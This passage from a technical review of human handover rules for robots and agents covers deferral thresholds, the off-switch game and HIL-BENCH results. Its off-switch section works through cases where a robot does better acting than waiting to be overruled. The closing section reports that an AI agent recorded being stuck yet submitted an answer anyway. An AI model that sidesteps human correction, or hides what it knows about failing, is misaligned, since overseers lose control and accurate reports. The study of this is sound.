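where λ brings SD to about the same size as the product. Cui and colleagues multiplied the other three quantities because each was noisy on its own, and squared the result to reduce the noise further. They scored steering and throttle separately and added 0.6 times the throttle score to the steering score.

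Suppose the 20 steering samples split 18 to 2 between two bins in one frame and 12 to 8 in the next. For the second frame, H is 0.67 nats, VR is 0.4, TD is 0.31 and their product is 0.084. If the third frame also splits 12 to 8, TD and the product drop to zero, although the network is just as uncertain as before. Only the SD term then contributes to the score.

The car hands control to the human driver when the sum of U over a short window exceeds a threshold. Summing reduces the effect of a single odd frame, and several moderately high scores in a row can trigger a handover.

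To test the score, Cui and colleagues ran the network in a town that was not in its training data and recorded collisions, crossings into the opposite lane and drives onto the kerb. A warning counted as correct if one of these infractions followed within 3, 5 or 10 steps. The combined score predicted infractions better than the spread of the steering or throttle samples alone. They published ROC curves without AUROC figures, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The simulation ran at about three frames a second, so even the 10-step window gave a driver little more than three seconds' notice. They also used test routes on which the network did badly. On ordinary routes, with fewer infractions, a larger share of the warnings would be false.

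The score varied more with the command than with how familiar the town was. In the training town with no other traffic, its median was 0.69 when the car followed the road and 0.87 when it turned right. The averages were 0.79 for the familiar town and 0.82 for the unfamiliar one. A single threshold would mostly pick out turns, and Cui and colleagues concluded that each command needs its own.

UAIL was designed to collect training data. Twelve people took over when the score was high, and infractions occurred at a rate of 14% during collection, compared with about 20% when control switched at random or when the program added noise to the steering. In the unfamiliar town, the network trained on UAIL data completed 61% of the junction tests, compared with 44% for random switching and 51% for added noise. In the training town, UAIL reached 74% and added noise 73%.

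The length of the window over which uncertainty is averaged can determine whether a robot hands over control when it should. Suppose the robot's uncertainty is 0.1 for 47 steps of a 50-step trip and 0.9 for the three steps at a dangerous junction. The average over the trip is 0.148, which is lower than on a harmless trip with a constant uncertainty of 0.2. The highest three-step average is 0.9 on the dangerous trip and 0.2 on the harmless one. With a ten-step window, the highest average on the dangerous trip is only 0.34, so a threshold of 0.5 would not trigger a handover at the junction.

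Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, found the same problem in a robot arm that follows written instructions. The usual score was the average entropy of the arm's action distributions over a whole run. They replaced it with the highest average over any 70 consecutive steps, and measured how well each score separated failed runs from successful ones.

| Tasks | AUROC, whole-run average | AUROC, highest window average |
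|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.845 | 0.908 |
| Different objects | 0.542 | 0.765 |
| Different goals | 0.641 | 0.837 |
| Ten long tasks | 0.468 | 0.699 |

Using only the highest value from any single step did worse than the plain average, because successful runs also contain brief, harmless spikes. On the long tasks, the AUROC rose as the window grew from 10 to 50 steps, then stayed roughly level from 50 to about 90 steps (2.5 to 4.5 seconds of movement). The full method also gives more weight to moments when the arm reverses direction and to the kinds of movement that best predict failure, which raised the AUROC on the long tasks to 0.838.

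Some of the gain may come from the length of the runs. A long run contains more windows than a short one, so its highest window average tends to be larger. Römer and colleagues found that failed runs lasted longer in their tests. If that is also true here, failed runs would score higher for that reason alone. The window still has a practical advantage because the robot can call for help as soon as one window's average exceeds the threshold, while the average over a whole run is known only when the run ends.

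### When a call is worth its cost

The best threshold depends on what mistakes and calls cost. Let p be the probability that the robot's own action is a mistake and e the probability that the operator's is. Let C be the cost of a mistake and c the cost of a call. Acting alone has an expected cost of pC, and calling has an expected cost of eC + c. The robot should call when pC is larger than eC + c, which means

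p > e + c/C

| Operator's error rate (e) | Cost of a call relative to a mistake (c/C) | Call when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 3% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 21% |
| 20% | 0.02 | 22% |

The last row could describe an operator who can see only a dark camera image. A robot with a 10% chance of a mistake should call the operator in the first case and act alone in the other two.

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state that for any measure of loss, the model should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of the call. They credit this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow, whose work on classifiers that may decline to answer goes back to 1957. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that Chow's original rule is the special case in which the expert is always right. The threshold is then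 c/C, so the robot needs only a confidence score. If calls are free, the robot compares its own error rate with the expert's, and the training method in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) leads to that rule.

Both error rates are hard to measure. An engineer can estimate p from the mistake rate among recorded steps with similar scores. But in a group of 100 steps, a rate of 3% has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so the engineer can't tell whether the true rate is above or below the threshold. The operator's error rate may be even harder to measure. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) considers agents that always learn the outcome but see an expert's answer only when they pay for it. Such an agent has no record of the expert's answers in the cases it handled alone.

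The derivation also assumes that the operator takes over for only one action per call. If the operator keeps control for k similar steps, a single call can prevent k times as many mistakes, and the threshold falls to e + c/(kC). With the figures in the first row and k = 10, the threshold is 1.2%. Counting the operator's time at each step would raise it again.

The timing of a handover also matters. Suppose two delivery robots each have a 30% chance of failing, one because it may take the wrong road at the next junction and the other because its battery is nearly flat. Calling for help can save the first delivery but probably not the second. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* argues that handing over control when the risk of failure passes a threshold is the best rule only if the benefit of stepping in always rises with that risk. If the agent waits a few steps, it gets more evidence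 about whether it needs help, but it may do something irreversible in the meantime.

### The off-switch game

The operator's reliability also affects whether a robot should let itself be overruled at all. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait. If it waits, a human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth zero. The robot's objective is to produce as much value for the human as possible, but it is uncertain of U. Its incentive to wait is

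Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U.

Suppose a robot is considering an action worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting for a human to decide is worth 8 if the human always blocks the bad action and allows the good one. If the human errs with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so acting at once is better when e is above one third. A robot that is more certain the action is good gains less from waiting. If the probability of a good action is 0.95, waiting is better only when e is below about 10%.

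Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(correction)

Here π′ measures how much more readily the human allows an action as its value rises. A correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's good judgement. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overrode it at random. The paper's example of a bad judge is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch.

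The result depends on the robot estimating its uncertainty accurately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. The cost rule has the same weakness. If a robot estimates its chance of a mistake at 1% when it is really 10%, it will not hand over control at a 3% threshold.

### Quantiles and call budgets

When nobody can quantify the harm from missed mistakes and needless calls, engineers usually set the threshold from recorded scores. Monteiro and colleagues tuned theirs. Tang and colleagues used Youden's index, which picks the threshold with the largest gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates. Youden's index works poorly when mistakes are rare. Under Youden's index, if 10 of 1,000 steps are mistakes, catching one more mistake offsets 99 needless calls, because one is a tenth of the 10 mistakes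 and 99 is a tenth of the 990 other steps.

A poorly chosen threshold can also produce poor predictions from a good confidence score. On the tasks with different objects, Tang and colleagues' full method had an AUROC of 0.793, but its yes-or-no predictions were right only 69% of the time. The arm succeeded in 68% of all its runs on those tasks, so predicting success every time would have been about as accurate.

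Another option is to base the threshold on a limit on the operator's time. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the operator chooses what share of steps may trigger a call. If that share is 1%, the program sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores from all the states the robot has visited so far. It does this for two scores, novelty and risk, and calls the operator if either exceeds its threshold. The novelty score is the disagreement within an ensemble of policies. The risk score comes from a network that estimates the chance of completing the task, and is meant to catch familiar but delicate moments, such as fitting a ring over a peg.

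On that ring task, novelty triggered a switch on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. Each is close to the 1% target, but they add up to nearly 2%, so an engineer who uses two scores should probably halve the target for each. After training with both scores, the robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 49 when the program left out either one.

Setting the threshold at a percentile controls how often the robot calls for help, not how many mistakes it makes. With a threshold at the 99th percentile, a nearly perfect policy calls on 1% of steps, and so does one that fails on a tenth of them. The call rate holds only in conditions like those in the recording. If a fifth of the steps are on snow and half of those exceed the threshold, the robot calls on about 11% of all steps.

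The program could keep to the budget by recomputing the percentile from the latest 1,000 steps. But after a week of snow, the robot would again call the operator on only 1% of steps, although it might need far more help than before, and this would put deliveries at risk. A fixed threshold protects the deliveries but gives the operator more work. Hoque and colleagues suggest changing the budget itself, for example by lowering it at night when fewer operators are available.

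### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction sets a threshold that comes with a guarantee. Instead of one action, the robot produces a set of plausible actions, and it calls when the set contains more than one. The procedure for the delivery robot would be:

1. Record the policy's action probabilities at N junctions where the correct action is known.
2. Score each junction as 1 minus the probability that the policy gave to the correct action.
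3. Choose an error level ε, sort the scores from low to high, and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
4. At a new junction, put every action with a probability of at least 1 − q in the set.

With 80 junctions and ε = 0.15, q is the 69th score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every action with a probability of at least 0.3. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the set contains only "left" and the robot goes left. If they are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, it contains both roads and the robot calls, even if both lead to the door.

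The set is guaranteed to contain the correct action with probability at least 1 − ε if the new junction comes from the same source as the recorded ones. In that case, its score is equally likely to take any of the 81 places in the combined ranking, so it falls among the lowest 69 with probability 69/81, or 85.2%. The guarantee holds even if the policy's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor policy produces larger sets and more calls.

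The guarantee is an average over all junctions. If a tenth of them are icy, the set could contain the correct action 90% of the time on clear pavements and 40% of the time on ice, and the average would still be 85%. The guarantee also does not apply separately to the junctions where the robot acts alone. If 60% of the sets hold a single action, which is correct 75% of the time, and the larger sets always include the correct action, the average is again 85%. But the robot is wrong at a quarter of the junctions it handles by itself.

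The assumption about the source of the data is a problem for agents because each action affects what they see next. The steps within a trip are therefore not independent, and a guarantee for each step becomes weaker over the whole trip. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that, without a model of how the steps depend on each other, the general upper limit on the risk over T steps is T times the risk of one step. If that risk is 15%, the risk over three steps could be as high as 45%.

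In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) avoid this by treating a whole task as one data point. The task's score is 1 minus the lowest probability that any correct option received at any step, so the guarantee covers all the steps together. They use this method for what they call uncertainty-aware policy steering. A robot arm's policy proposes ten possible movements, a learned simulator predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes the results in words. A second vision-language model then assigns a probability to each description and to "none of the above". The conformal set determines what happens next.

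| Options in the set | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| One movement | carries it out |
| Two or more options | asks the user what they meant |
| Only "none of the above" | asks a person to steer, then trains on the correction |

The last two rows separate a missing fact from a missing skill. The model that gives the probabilities keeps the sets small by first listing what the user might mean and averaging over those meanings. For example, "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" could mean the left or the right hole.

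Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system on 80 tasks with ε = 0.15. Given an ambiguous instruction to put a cup in one of two bins, the arm succeeded in 50% of 20 trials without calibration, 65% with clarifying questions and 80% after training on corrections. People steered for about 6% of each run, with each question counted as one step. They steered for 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when disagreement within an ensemble triggered the calls for help.

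After training, the success rate over clear and ambiguous instructions combined was 85% for the cup, which Yuan and colleagues take as support for the guarantee. It averaged about 73% for inserting a block and 68% in a simulated task. These lower rates do not contradict the guarantee, which covers only whether the set contains the right options and assumes that the simulator and the descriptions are correct. The arm can still fail to carry out a correctly chosen movement.

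### Using the expert's action during training

During training, an expert is often present at every step, so the rule can compare the policy's actions with the expert's. DAgger, a standard imitation learning method, works in this setting. The policy and the expert share control, the expert supplies the correct action for every state they reach, and the program retrains the policy on the growing set of states and correct actions. The original version chooses who acts at random, with weighted probabilities, so the policy may carry out a dangerous action.

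*DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) replaced the coin toss with a test based on dropout. The program runs the learner N times and calculates the share of sampled actions that lie within a distance τ of the expert's action. If this share is at least p, the learner acts, using the average of its samples. Otherwise the expert acts.

Suppose the expert steers straight ahead, half the learner's samples point 20° left and half 20° right, and the threshold τ is 5°. None of the samples is within 5° of the expert's action, so the expert acts. A simpler rule, which Menda and colleagues adapted from SafeDAgger, compares the expert's action with a single output of the learner, computed without dropout. If that output is near 0°, the rule lets the learner act, although the learner has probably not learned what to do in that situation.

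Menda and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated running body, with τ = 0.3 and p = 0.6, and measured safety by the reward that learner and expert earned together. This reward stayed at the level of the expert acting alone with DropoutDAgger, but fell with all the other rules that let the learner act. The learner improved about as fast with DropoutDAgger as with those rules. In a second task, where a car had to leave a room using noisy distance readings, DropoutDAgger had the best results for both safety and learning. However, the two thresholds need tuning, because if τ is too small or p is too large, the expert stays in charge almost all the time and the learner learns little more than from ordinary demonstrations.

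A delivery robot working alone cannot decide when to call its operator by comparing its own action with the operator's. It would need the operator's action at every junction, and if it had that, it could simply carry it out. SafeDAgger instead trains a separate classifier, while the expert is still available, to predict where the policy and the expert would disagree. UAIL needs the expert's actions as training data but not to decide when to switch.

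### Handing control back

If the robot calls the operator and takes control back at the same threshold, small changes in the score can make control switch back and forth. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.52, 0.48, 0.51 and 0.47 cause four changes of control in four steps. If the operator instead keeps control until the score drops below 0.3, control changes only once. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds a hysteresis band, and thermostats use one to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds.

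*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) applied this to SafeDAgger. The robot asks the supervisor to take over when its classifier predicts a large disagreement between them. While the supervisor is steering, the program no longer needs a prediction, because it can compare the supervisor's actions directly with what the robot would have done. Control returns to the robot when the difference falls below a second, stricter threshold. DropoutDAgger's test could also be used to decide when to return control to a deployed robot, since the operator's actions are available while the operator is in control.

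Longer interventions can take less of a supervisor's time, because each change of control has a cost of its own. If a change takes as long as L actions, the total burden is

B = L × (number of changes) + (number of supervisor actions)

Ten interventions of two actions each come to 20L + 20, and two interventions of ten actions each come to 4L + 20. If L is 5, the totals are 120 and 40.

In a test with a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a cloth, each method had ten trials.

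| Method | Successes | Changes of control | Supervisor actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | none | none |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 |

LazyDAgger needed more actions from the supervisor but far fewer changes of control, so the total burden on the supervisor was lower whenever a change took more than 0.28 times as long as an action. SafeDAgger ran out of moves in five of its eight failures, which Hoque and colleagues attribute to control returning to the robot too early. The other three happened because the robot did not call the supervisor when it should have. Both of LazyDAgger's failures had this same cause, as expected, because the two methods use the same rule for calling the supervisor.

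Comparing actions can keep the operator in control needlessly, for example when the operator and the robot prefer different roads around a park. ThriftyDAgger also checks the risk of failure. It gives the operator control when risk is above the 99th percentile, and returns control to the robot when risk is below the median and the robot's action differs from the operator's by less than average. Because both conditions for returning control must hold, the operator can still be kept in control needlessly, but the risk condition stops the robot from taking over in a dangerous place just because the two actions match.

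Ten people tried these methods while supervising three simulated robots and playing a memory card game between calls. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with LazyDAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. In the same order, the participants stepped in 7.9, 10.0 and 22.1 times and found 33, 21 and 18 pairs of cards. ThriftyDAgger differs from the other two both in when it calls the supervisor and in when it returns control, so the study does not show how much each difference contributed to the improvement.

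## What happened when agents deferred on their own scores

Help from a good expert usually raises an agent's reward no matter when the agent asks for it, so checking whether an agent that uses a confidence score to decide when to ask outperforms one that never asks is a weak test of the score. A stronger test is whether it outperforms an agent that asks equally often at random moments.

### Asking for advice while learning

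Several earlier studies used confidence scores to speed up training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues let a learning agent ask a demonstrator for an action whenever it was uncertain, a method they call Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice (RCMP). The agent's network has five output heads, each estimating the return from every action. The uncertainty score is the variance of the five estimates for each action, averaged over the actions. Suppose the estimates are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for going left, and all 0.5 for going right. The variances are 0.08 and 0, so the score is 0.04. This is below the threshold of 0.11 used in their first test, so the agent would act without asking.

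That test was a grid with holes, where an agent next to a hole had a 25% chance of falling in, whichever action it took. The demonstrator followed the best possible policy and could advise the agent for at most 700 steps. RCMP learned faster than an agent without advice and one that asked for advice at random. It tied with "importance advising", in which the demonstrator gives advice whenever its estimates for the best and worst actions differ widely. Random asking and importance advising both used all 700 steps, while RCMP stopped asking early in training. Importance advising also requires the demonstrator to watch every step.

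In the video game Pong, RCMP did better than all three alternatives and again used less advice than the two that received any. However, its lead is less certain than it looks, because the experiment had only 20 repetitions and the published curves show 60% confidence intervals.

The agent that asked at random received more advice and learned less, which is good evidence that timing mattered. It is weaker evidence that the score picked the right states, because RCMP made nearly all its requests early in training and Da Silva and colleagues did not compare it with an agent that asks from the start until it reaches a limit.

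In the thesis *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning*, Nuttall (2022) kept the RCMP rule but changed the score, comparing dropout, an ensemble and a variance network, which learns to predict how noisy its own value estimates are. Dropout would have disturbed the agent's estimates, so Nuttall applied it to a separate network that trained alongside the agent, and ran that network ten times per state. The agents learned to balance a pole on a cart, swing up a jointed arm, drive a weak car out of a valley and land a spacecraft. Each could ask a trained teacher for up to 2,000 actions. The table gives the total reward from regular tests during training, averaged over 15 runs (higher is better).

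| Task | No advice | Dropout | Ensemble | Variance network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1,166 | 1,212 | 1,254 | 1,463 |
| Acrobot | −15,176 | −13,959 | −12,857 | −11,154 |
| Mountain Car | −11,712 | −11,506 | −10,818 | −10,906 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,135 | 1,858 | 1,992 | 1,967 |

Dropout performed worst of the three scores on every task, but always better than no advice. On Lunar Lander, the differences between the scores were much smaller than the variation between runs. On Cartpole, the dropout agent used all its advice within 30 episodes, while the agent with a variance network had made only 409 requests after 100 episodes.

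The dropout agent spent its budget so quickly because its uncertainty rose as it learned. Nuttall could not explain the rise, but a likely cause is that the spread from dropout grows with the size of the output, as Verdoja and Kyrki found. The Cartpole agent earns one point per step, with a discount factor of 0.995, so the discounted return from the start of an episode is about 19 points for 20 steps and about 127 for the full 200. If the spread grows in proportion to this return, its variance becomes about 44 times as large as the agent improves from 20 steps to 200.

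Thresholds on value estimates also depend on the scale of the reward. Nuttall needed a threshold of 0.05 for Acrobot and 16 for Lunar Lander. The thesis therefore proposes that the agent ask for help when its current uncertainty is higher than a share q of its recent scores. This share starts at 0.75, rises by 0.05 when the latest episode had a higher reward than the recent average, and otherwise falls, so an improving agent asks less often. The change cut the dropout agent's requests on Cartpole by a third. Dropout still came last on three tasks, while the ensemble came last on Lunar Lander.

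On Lunar Lander, the variance network's estimates were much worse calibrated than the ensemble's (an error of 5.66 compared with 1.11), yet the agent using the variance network learned about as well or better. Nuttall suggests that calibration may not matter much for deciding when to ask for advice. No agent in the experiments asked at random moments, so the gains over learning without advice do not show that any of the scores was a good way to decide when to ask.

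A robot can also share control with a person instead of handing it over completely. In Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot tries to recognise the task from earlier sessions. The arm's movement is

a = βa_R + (1 − β)a_H

where a_R is the robot's proposed movement, a_H is the person's, and β is the robot's confidence, between 0 and 1. If β is 0.75 and the robot proposes 4 cm per second to the left while the person steers 4 cm per second to the right, the arm moves left at 2 cm per second.

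The confidence comes from a separate network that learns to distinguish recorded joystick behaviour from distorted copies of it, so it measures whether the person is doing something familiar. Dropout would measure whether the robot's own proposals vary. In simulations and a user study, the method matched existing shared-control methods on known goals and did better than imitation learning on new tasks. Jonnavittula and Losey also compared it with DropoutDAgger.

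### A language model as the expert

Monteiro and colleagues finished training their agents before letting them ask for help. Their method, Adaptive Safety through Knowledge (ASK), queries a language model when the entropy of the averaged dropout passes exceeds a threshold. Each size of frozen lake had 300 layouts of holes, split equally between training, tuning and testing. An agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The language models were from the Qwen2.5 family and had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters.

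On new layouts of the size used in training, the language models gave almost no benefit. The policy alone received a reward of 0.93 on 6 × 6 maps, 0.86 on 7 × 7 maps and 0.79 on 8 × 8 maps. With the best language model, the rewards were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.79. Most requests didn't change the agent's action. On 8 × 8 maps, the agent consulted the smallest model on 59% of steps, but the advice changed the action in only 0.13% of cases. The 3-billion-parameter model changed more actions and reduced the reward to 0.71.

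The results were very different when an agent trained on 8 × 8 maps had to cross smaller ones.

| Map | Policy alone | With 14B model | With 32B model | With 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 6 × 6 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

In all these tests the agent consulted a large language model at every step. The gain came from that model, which received the policy's suggested action and changed it about half the time. A program that always consulted the model, with no uncertainty estimate, would have taken the same actions, so the gain cannot be credited to using the score to decide when to consult it.

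It is also unclear how much the policy's suggestion contributed. Working alone on maps of the original sizes, the language models scored near zero on the test layouts but as much as 0.6 to 0.8 on the tuning layouts, and the paper does not explain the gap. Monteiro and colleagues also rely on these results for the smaller maps, where they report no separate test. The prompt also supplied much of the guidance. It gave the positions of the agent and the goal, described the cells one and two steps away in each direction, and told the model to avoid unsafe cells and move towards the goal. A short program could follow the same instructions, but the experiments did not include one because the aim was to show a general way of combining policies with language models.

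On 7 × 7 maps, with five of the seven language models, the agent made no requests on the tuning layouts but made one at every step on the test layouts, although both sets were of the same kind. Many failed runs also lasted 100 steps in tuning but stopped at 61 in testing. Some setting other than the layouts probably changed between the two, so the 100% request rate may not reflect how uncertain the policy was.

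On maps of the original sizes, the tuned thresholds averaged 0.48 nats with the 72-billion-parameter model as the expert and more than 1.06 with the 3- and 14-billion-parameter models. The maximum for four actions is 1.39 nats. Tuning for reward therefore made the agent ask a reliable expert more readily, in line with the cost rule p > e + c/C. A threshold tuned with one expert may be wrong for another, even if the policy stays the same.

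The paper does not say whether the policies trained with dropout, so part of the measured uncertainty may be damage from the missing units.

### Requests at random moments

Danesh and colleagues built their benchmark, YRC-Bench, for agents that never meet the expert during training. Such an agent can't tune its threshold with the expert, so they train a second, weaker agent on a small number of the training tasks and let the fully trained agent act as its expert. They then use the threshold that earns this pair the most reward. With delivery robots, a robot trained on only ten streets of a town would stand in for the robot in an unfamiliar town, and a robot trained on the whole town would stand in for its operator.

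The 19 environments are three sets of grid puzzles, 11 video games and five tasks for a robot arm. Danesh and colleagues left out environments in which the weak agent poorly imitated the real agent in trouble. Besides confidence scores, they tested three rules that need no tuning: always use the expert, never use the expert, and toss a coin at every step. Methods tuned on the simulated pair came first in 14 environments, and one of these three rules came first in each of the other five.

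Asking for help at random, with a tuned probability, did so well on this benchmark for a simple reason. If the expert is better than the agent by about the same amount in every state, each step of help is equally useful, and only the number of requests matters. A confidence score can beat random requests only if help is more useful at some moments than at others and the score identifies those moments.

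When Danesh and colleagues tuned the thresholds on the real test tasks with the real expert, results hardly changed in most environments, so badly chosen thresholds were not the main problem. Two video games were the clearest exceptions. The larger gains came from the rule trained directly on the test tasks, which was a neural network instead of a threshold. In 15 of the 19 environments, such networks did better when given the raw observation than when given only the policy's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to do a task alone learns little readily usable information about when it needs help. None of the 23 methods sampled the policy with dropout, so the benchmark does not show how dropout would have compared.

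### Confident pursuit of the wrong goal

In CoinRun, a platform game and one of those video games, Trinh and colleagues moved the coin from its usual place at the far right. The agent asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall. The expert was a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, and it took over for one step per request. They ran the agent on 1,000 levels with five scores computed from its outputs: the entropy, the probabilities of the most likely action and of the action it sampled, and the raw scores behind those two probabilities.

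Agents that used any of the five scores to decide when to ask the expert for help earned more than agents that never asked, and the five scores worked about equally well. But an agent that asked equally often at random did significantly better than any of them. An anomaly detector applied to the agent's internal features did only as well as random requests, and the same detector applied to the screen image did barely better than the five scores. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked because they were spread over the whole level, so the expert could often steer the agent before it had jumped over the coin.

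The request rates also suggest that the agent's scores did not respond to the change. Trinh and colleagues set each threshold at a percentile of the scores from ordinary training levels. A threshold set to trigger requests on 20% of training steps also triggered them on very close to 20% of steps in the changed levels. If the scores had reflected the change, the rate should have risen.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways for an agent to fail in new conditions. It can lose its abilities, for example when a change of contrast spoils its view of the game, or it can keep them and pursue the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralization. The agent tested with moved coins fails in the second way, since it still runs and jumps competently. During training, running right and reaching the coin earned the same reward,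 so the data favoured neither goal.

Suppose every customer in a delivery robot's training lived behind a blue door at the end of a street, and the robot learned to drive to the end of the street. When a new customer has a blue door halfway along, the robot drives past it. Every dropout pass might give "forward" a probability of 0.95, because nothing in training made the network respond to the door. The divergence is then zero and the entropy only 0.29 bits, the same as on an ordinary street. The scores may rise at the end of the street, where trips finished in training but this one doesn't, which would match the requests for help at the wall in CoinRun. Trinh and colleagues did not test dropout, so its failure in CoinRun is an inference, based on the fact that switching off units cannot by itself supply a goal the network never learned.

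An ensemble could detect the error if some of its members learned the right goal. If one of ten networks were certain to stop at the door and the other nine were certain to drive on, the divergence would be 0.47 bits. But both goals earn the same reward in training, so whether any member learns the right one is a matter of chance. The robot would need some training trips on which the two goals lead to different places, and more deliveries to the ends of streets would not provide them.

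Trinh and colleagues then trained two request rules directly on the changed levels, with the expert available. The first saw the screen image and asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second saw only the agent's internal features and asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin at all, which would limit any score computed from them.

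Both trained rules still earned more than every other method and more than the expert acting alone. The ledge rule's result therefore shows that an agent can time its requests well without detecting its mistakes, if they tend to happen in recognisable places. But the rule had to learn those places from the changed levels, which a deployed agent would not have seen.

There are also theoretical limits on how rarely an agent can ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025) measures success by the product of the payoffs from all steps, so a single payoff of zero makes the whole product zero. The paper proves that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking on a constant share of steps or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The share can shrink towards zero if the expert's behaviour belongs to a class simple enough to learn and the agent can apply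 an answer to similar situations. An agent that cannot tell a street with a blue door from one without would have trouble meeting the second condition.

### Training the request itself

A rule for when to ask for help can also be learned from the outcomes of earlier requests. In a 2026 study of robots exploring tunnels and outdoor areas, Jiang and colleagues trained a network to choose between carrying on and alerting the operator. Its inputs are the robot's recent movements, the ground covered and a map of nearby obstacles. The network also predicts how much progress the robot will make with and without help, and these predictions shape the features it uses for the decision.

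The training data came from 134 simulated missions, and a model based on 27 real operators supplied extra examples of help. Exploring new ground earns a reward of 1. A request that leads to help and then to progress earns between 6 and 11, depending on the area gained. A request loses a point if the help achieves nothing, or if nobody responds and the robot makes progress anyway. This reward encourages unnecessary requests, because a robot that could manage alone still earns more by asking, as long as the operator responds.

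In a trial with a real four-legged robot, the learned rule raised alerts less often than a fixed one. Twenty people each supervised the robot for three ten-minute sessions while also checking its photographs of objects. The fixed rule raised an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had covered no new ground for 10 seconds.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
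| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Participants' trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The fixed rule depends on the robot's movement, not its policy's confidence, so the study does not show that a learned rule beats a dropout or entropy score.

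A simulated comparison comes closer to testing that. One rival method applied fixed thresholds to the network's two predictions, so the robot asked for help when expected progress was below 0.2 alone and above 0.2 with help. With simulated novice operators, that robot explored 205 m², compared with 217 m² for the full method and 190 m² for the fixed movement rule. Most of the gain over the movement rule therefore came from predicting the two outcomes. Jiang and colleagues also replayed 40 situations with and without help, and found that help added 7.7 m² on average. A confidence score doesn't estimate how much the expert can contribute.

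Language-model agents have a similar difficulty with timing. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about those facts. The agent kept control throughout, so it was seeking clarification rather than fully deferring. The table shows how often four leading models from early 2026, since replaced by newer versions, succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

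| Model | Database, all facts given | Database, must ask | Programming, all facts given | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The two GPT models found only 14% to 27% of the missing facts because they rarely asked. On the database tasks, Gemini found 59% and Claude found 61%, but only 36% of Gemini's questions were relevant, compared with 54% of Claude's. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. An agent therefore needs a rule that makes it act on the uncertainty it detects.

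Most of the gaps also became visible only during the work, so a single confidence check at the start of a task would miss them. When Claude had to ask its questions from the task description alone, it found 11% of the missing facts, compared with 61% when it could also look at the database.

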